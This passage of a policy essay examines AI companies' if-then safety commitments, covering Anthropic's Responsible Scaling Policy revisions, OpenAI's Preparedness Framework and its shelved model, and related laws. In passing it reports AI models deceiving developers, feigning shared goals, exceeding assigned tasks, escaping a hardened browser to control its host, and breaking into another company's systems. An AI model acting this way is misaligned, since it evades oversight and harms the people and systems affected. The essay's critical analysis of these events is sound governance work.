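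After an alarm, the company could run a second test and pay for the safeguards only if that test also raises an alarm. If the second test also had a 2% false alarm rate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, the chance of paying because of a false alarm on any of the 20 models would fall to about 0.8%. But if each test catches 90% of truly dangerous models, the two together catch only 81%, so the worried side may reject this plan. The mistakes also may not be independent, because a model that memorised the answers to one test may have memorised those to the other.

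Also, only sceptics who doubt that the trigger will fire can expect to give up little by making the promise. Someone who expects AI to pass the tests soon, but thinks this will do no great harm, is agreeing to bear the burden of safeguards they consider pointless. The promise doesn't offer them a compromise, and they should judge it by the threshold probability, like any other precaution.

A trigger may also fire much sooner than the sceptic expected. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. The company promises to sufficiently minimise the risks of a High model before releasing it, and those of a Critical model during development too. After the framework was revised in April 2025, a critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company still hadn't worked out how to respond to Critical abilities.

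Less than a year and a half later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. One way for a model to reach that level is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. In tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer running it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. By its own account, then, the company did what it had promised to do if a model reached that level. A sceptic who had supported the promise in the belief that no model would get there for decades would have been wrong about how soon it would delay OpenAI's work.

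The worried side also takes a risk. If emptying the hospital takes eight hours and the water takes six to reach the town from the bridge, the council will keep its promise and patients will still drown. Karnofsky admits that nobody may ever be able to rule out that a model has crossed a tripwire, and that people who think the danger is huge and imminent will probably find no such promise cautious enough. He also thinks these promises suit sudden catastrophes better than the kind of harm Vredenburgh worried about, which builds up through many small incidents.

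### What two opposing camps agreed on

In 2025 some of the best-known opponents in the AI debate tried to find out how much they agreed on. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*, were on one side. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were on the other. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor have also tried to explain why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

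At a workshop that July, members of both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which the two camps revised until everyone could sign it. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists 11 points of agreement.

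Three of the promises are conditional on "strong AGI", which the group defines as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

- Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology.
- If somebody develops and deploys strong AGI in the near future, it won't be a normal technology.
- If AI improves very rapidly in secret, that will be dangerous and perhaps catastrophic.

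When Narayanan and Kapoor signed the second point, they conceded that their own view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI arrives within a decade. They don't expect this, because they think AI would have to learn from long experience in the real world. But they have said in advance what would count against their view, which few people in this debate do.

None of the three points is an if-then commitment, because nobody promised to do anything. The group agreed that governments should look out for a secret burst of progress, but did not settle how fast the progress would have to be, who would measure it, or what a government should do if it found one. The two camps were still working together on ways to measure which future we are heading for. If they succeed, those measures could serve as triggers.

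They agreed on measures they would support in any future. They want outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, research on making AI behave as people intend, and governments with enough expertise to follow the industry. They also think current AI systems should not control things like nuclear weapons autonomously. Under the sure-thing principle, they can commit to these measures without specifying a trigger.

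Some of the remaining points are forecasts. For instance, all five expected strong AGI to arrive no earlier than 2029, though the *AI 2027* camp only barely did. A year later, Lifland and his fellow forecasters thought AI that good might well arrive before 2028, so the five may no longer agree on this. Agreement on the conditional points is more likely to still hold, because a new date for strong AGI doesn't change what people think would follow from it.

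The group also agreed that AI would soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scores are weak evidence of whether AI can do the corresponding jobs. So they would have good reason to reject a promise that took effect at a certain score, and to consider one that depended on what AI does outside the laboratory.

### Anthropic's promise

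Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes this as a public promise not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The company promised to pause if necessary, whatever its competitors did. The table lists the main changes to the policy, based on the policy texts and Anthropic's own list of updates.

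| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | The promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards stayed. If a model could survive and copy itself without help, that would now lead to more tests instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. The longest gap between full assessments grew from three months to six. |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic added a trigger for models that could greatly help state weapons programmes, and split its trigger for AI that does AI research into two levels. |
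| 2.2, May 2025 | The security standard for the more dangerous models no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing them. |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic gave up the promise to keep its own models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. |

Some of the early changes came from experience. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and not designed one set of tests to establish the safety margin its policy required. It judged that none of this had made its models noticeably less safe. That is plausible, but Anthropic was judging its own work, and it also relaxed the three-month deadline it had missed.

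The policy became even harder to apply as models approached the triggers. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first trigger for automated AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of the policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately get a worse result than they could get together. If one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. For example, if a careful company is three months ahead of a careless one and pauses for six months, the technology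 arrives only three months later, and the careless company builds it first. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match their precautions. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay if a competitor is close behind and careless, or if it can't tell how careful that competitor is.

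That gap is the main argument against the rewrite. People who fear an AI catastrophe worry most about several companies racing while at least one cuts corners, and the promise now lapses in that situation. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to know which case applies. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, so critics can fairly ask why it made an unconditional promise then and withdrew it when it could no longer easily show, using its own tests, that the trigger was far away.

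Anthropic has a reasonable answer to the first complaint, because pausing alone might make things worse. To allow for this, Karnofsky suggested in 2024 that early promises include an escape clause for when a competitor who isn't bound by them is about to take the lead. He also warned that nobody should expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits. The second complaint is harder to answer. In an if-then commitment, the worried side stops demanding a pause today in exchange for the promise of one later. If the company can withdraw that promise as the trigger approaches, the worried side has given up its demand and received nothing in return.

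Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite partly as a way to make its decisions more open and accountable. The company now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and grades itself on them in public. A later update let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. Readers of those reports may learn more about the danger than they would have under the old policy, but they have less assurance that Anthropic will stop because of it.

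The trigger for a "highly capable" model may be close. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that the term means a model that could double the 2018–2024 pace of AI progress. Lifland and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 1.7 in November, which isn't far below that, though they may have used a different baseline. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and still includes an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

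### What would people have promised in 2020?

When a company changes the trigger in an if-then commitment, it may have learned that the old one was a poor sign of danger, or it may have found the promise inconvenient. Some people who want a pause propose a retroactive test to tell the difference. They ask what people would have put in a commitment like this in 2020, before anyone had such models to sell, and want companies to act as though they had signed it.

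A sensible person in 2020 might well have written that if an AI system deceives its developers or pretends to share their goals, the developers should stop until they know what to do about it. Researchers have since seen models do both. On this view, AI companies should already have paused, at least until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and the companies put them in place. This holds even if the evidence is ambiguous, because precautions are meant for when a system looks as though it might be dangerous.

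The test shows how easily people get used to things. An AI researcher shown today's results in 2020 would probably have been more alarmed than most are now, and familiarity isn't evidence of safety.

But nobody signed anything in 2020, so whoever applies the test has to choose the promises, and can choose ones whose conditions have since been met. The same imaginary researcher might also have wanted a pause when AI could pass a law exam, and few people now think that pause would have been worthwhile. Supposing a fact indicatively also differs from supposing it subjunctively. A researcher in 2020 who supposed that an AI would deceive its developers was probably picturing a far more powerful machine than the first ones that did, so the promise's condition would have been met in circumstances its author never imagined.

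Anthropic gave a reason of this kind in 2024, when it decided that a model's ability to copy itself, at the level the company had first considered, didn't call for stronger safeguards after all. To judge whether Anthropic was learning or backsliding, it would help to know whether it could have given the same reason before any model came near the trigger, and whether people with nothing to gain from the change agreed. The retroactive test can't settle such a case, but under it the company has to explain the change.

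### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to weigh the model's increased persistence at finishing tasks against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's decision is close to what the imaginary promise of 2020 required.

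It is less clear whether any real promise required it. The Preparedness Framework's triggers mostly concern what a model can do, such as carrying out cyberattacks, rather than whether it is honest. Honesty matters indirectly, because once a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI has to guard against the model misusing that ability on its own initiative as well as against criminals using it. GPT-6 Astra was at that level, and its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, presumably was too. If so, the framework barred OpenAI from releasing the successor until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk. OpenAI explained in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that it had also set up an alignment test that a model had to pass before staff could use it internally.

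OpenAI had a written duty to keep the risk low and a procedure for checking, but it doesn't seem to have published a level of deception at which it would have to shelve a model. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests and "didn't quite meet the bar". Without a published bar, outsiders couldn't have predicted the decision from the framework, or shown that OpenAI had broken a promise if it had gone ahead with the model. The framework also lets OpenAI's leaders reject the advice of its safety group, though a committee of the board oversees them.

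OpenAI's decision is still some evidence of how it will act, because a company that gives up a launch a few weeks away, at some loss to itself, may do so again. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide whether its potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A discretionary decision to stop gives the public little evidence of what the company will do next time, when the model may be more profitable or a competitor closer.

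In an earlier pause, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking ability. That pause also had little to do with a trigger. It was more like what Cappelen and colleagues call accident leveraging, except that OpenAI imposed the pause on itself.

### What would make such a promise hold?

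The council's promise has several advantages over those of the AI companies. Anyone can read the gauge, and the councillors don't own it. Voters can remove the councillors if they ignore it. The next town gains nothing if this one evacuates its hospital, whereas an AI company that stops may lose customers to one that doesn't.

A *measurable trigger* is hard to write for AI. Precise triggers often turn out to measure the wrong thing, which is partly why Anthropic moved from fixed tests in 2023 to written arguments that a model is safe. It now considers lists of required safeguards "overly rigid". But a company can nearly always produce an argument, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. A vaguer trigger therefore depends more on who judges whether it has been met.

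An *outside judge* would need access to the models and nothing to lose by giving bad news. Anthropic's rules for its reviewers are good as written. Reviewers must have no financial stake in the company and no close personal ties to its staff, and they may publish their criticisms. But the policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. Reviewers also can't stop a release. The chief executive and another senior official decide, and the board and the trust must also approve if the argument relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

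Laws have begun to penalize companies for breaking such promises. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is little to a company that spends billions on computing. A company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore punish a company for breaking a promise, but not for openly replacing it with a weaker one, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

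Companies can also keep their most ambitious promises out of the law's reach. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that its separate Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices the law doesn't require. Anthropic also addresses California's requirements in a separate document. If either company broke a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy, a court might find that it had broken no law.

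The European Union goes further. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to define levels of risk in advance and not to proceed when the risk is unacceptable, which amounts to an if-then commitment. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. But the companies still write their own definitions of unacceptable risk. In the United States, a 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make developers of the most advanced systems submit them to government testing or pay at least $1 million a day. It would not automatically block a model that did badly, and Congress hasn't passed it.

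None of this fully solves the problem of competitors who aren't bound, which was Anthropic's stated reason for retreating. OpenAI has its own escape clause. It wrote in a post about its 2025 update that it might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism. As conditions, OpenAI promised to confirm that the situation had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and not to increase the overall risk meaningfully. But if every company has such a clause, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their rules.

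OpenAI has since asked for rules that would bind all the leading developers. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. At each new limit, every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to do to pass.

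Those are the details that companies will find hardest to agree on once they know who is about to reach the limit. In 2023 a promise to pause was easy to make, even for sceptics, because hardly anyone expected to have to keep it soon. By late 2026 OpenAI had crossed one of its highest triggers and Anthropic could no longer easily rule out having crossed one of its own, so anyone who signs now has to expect to keep the promise.
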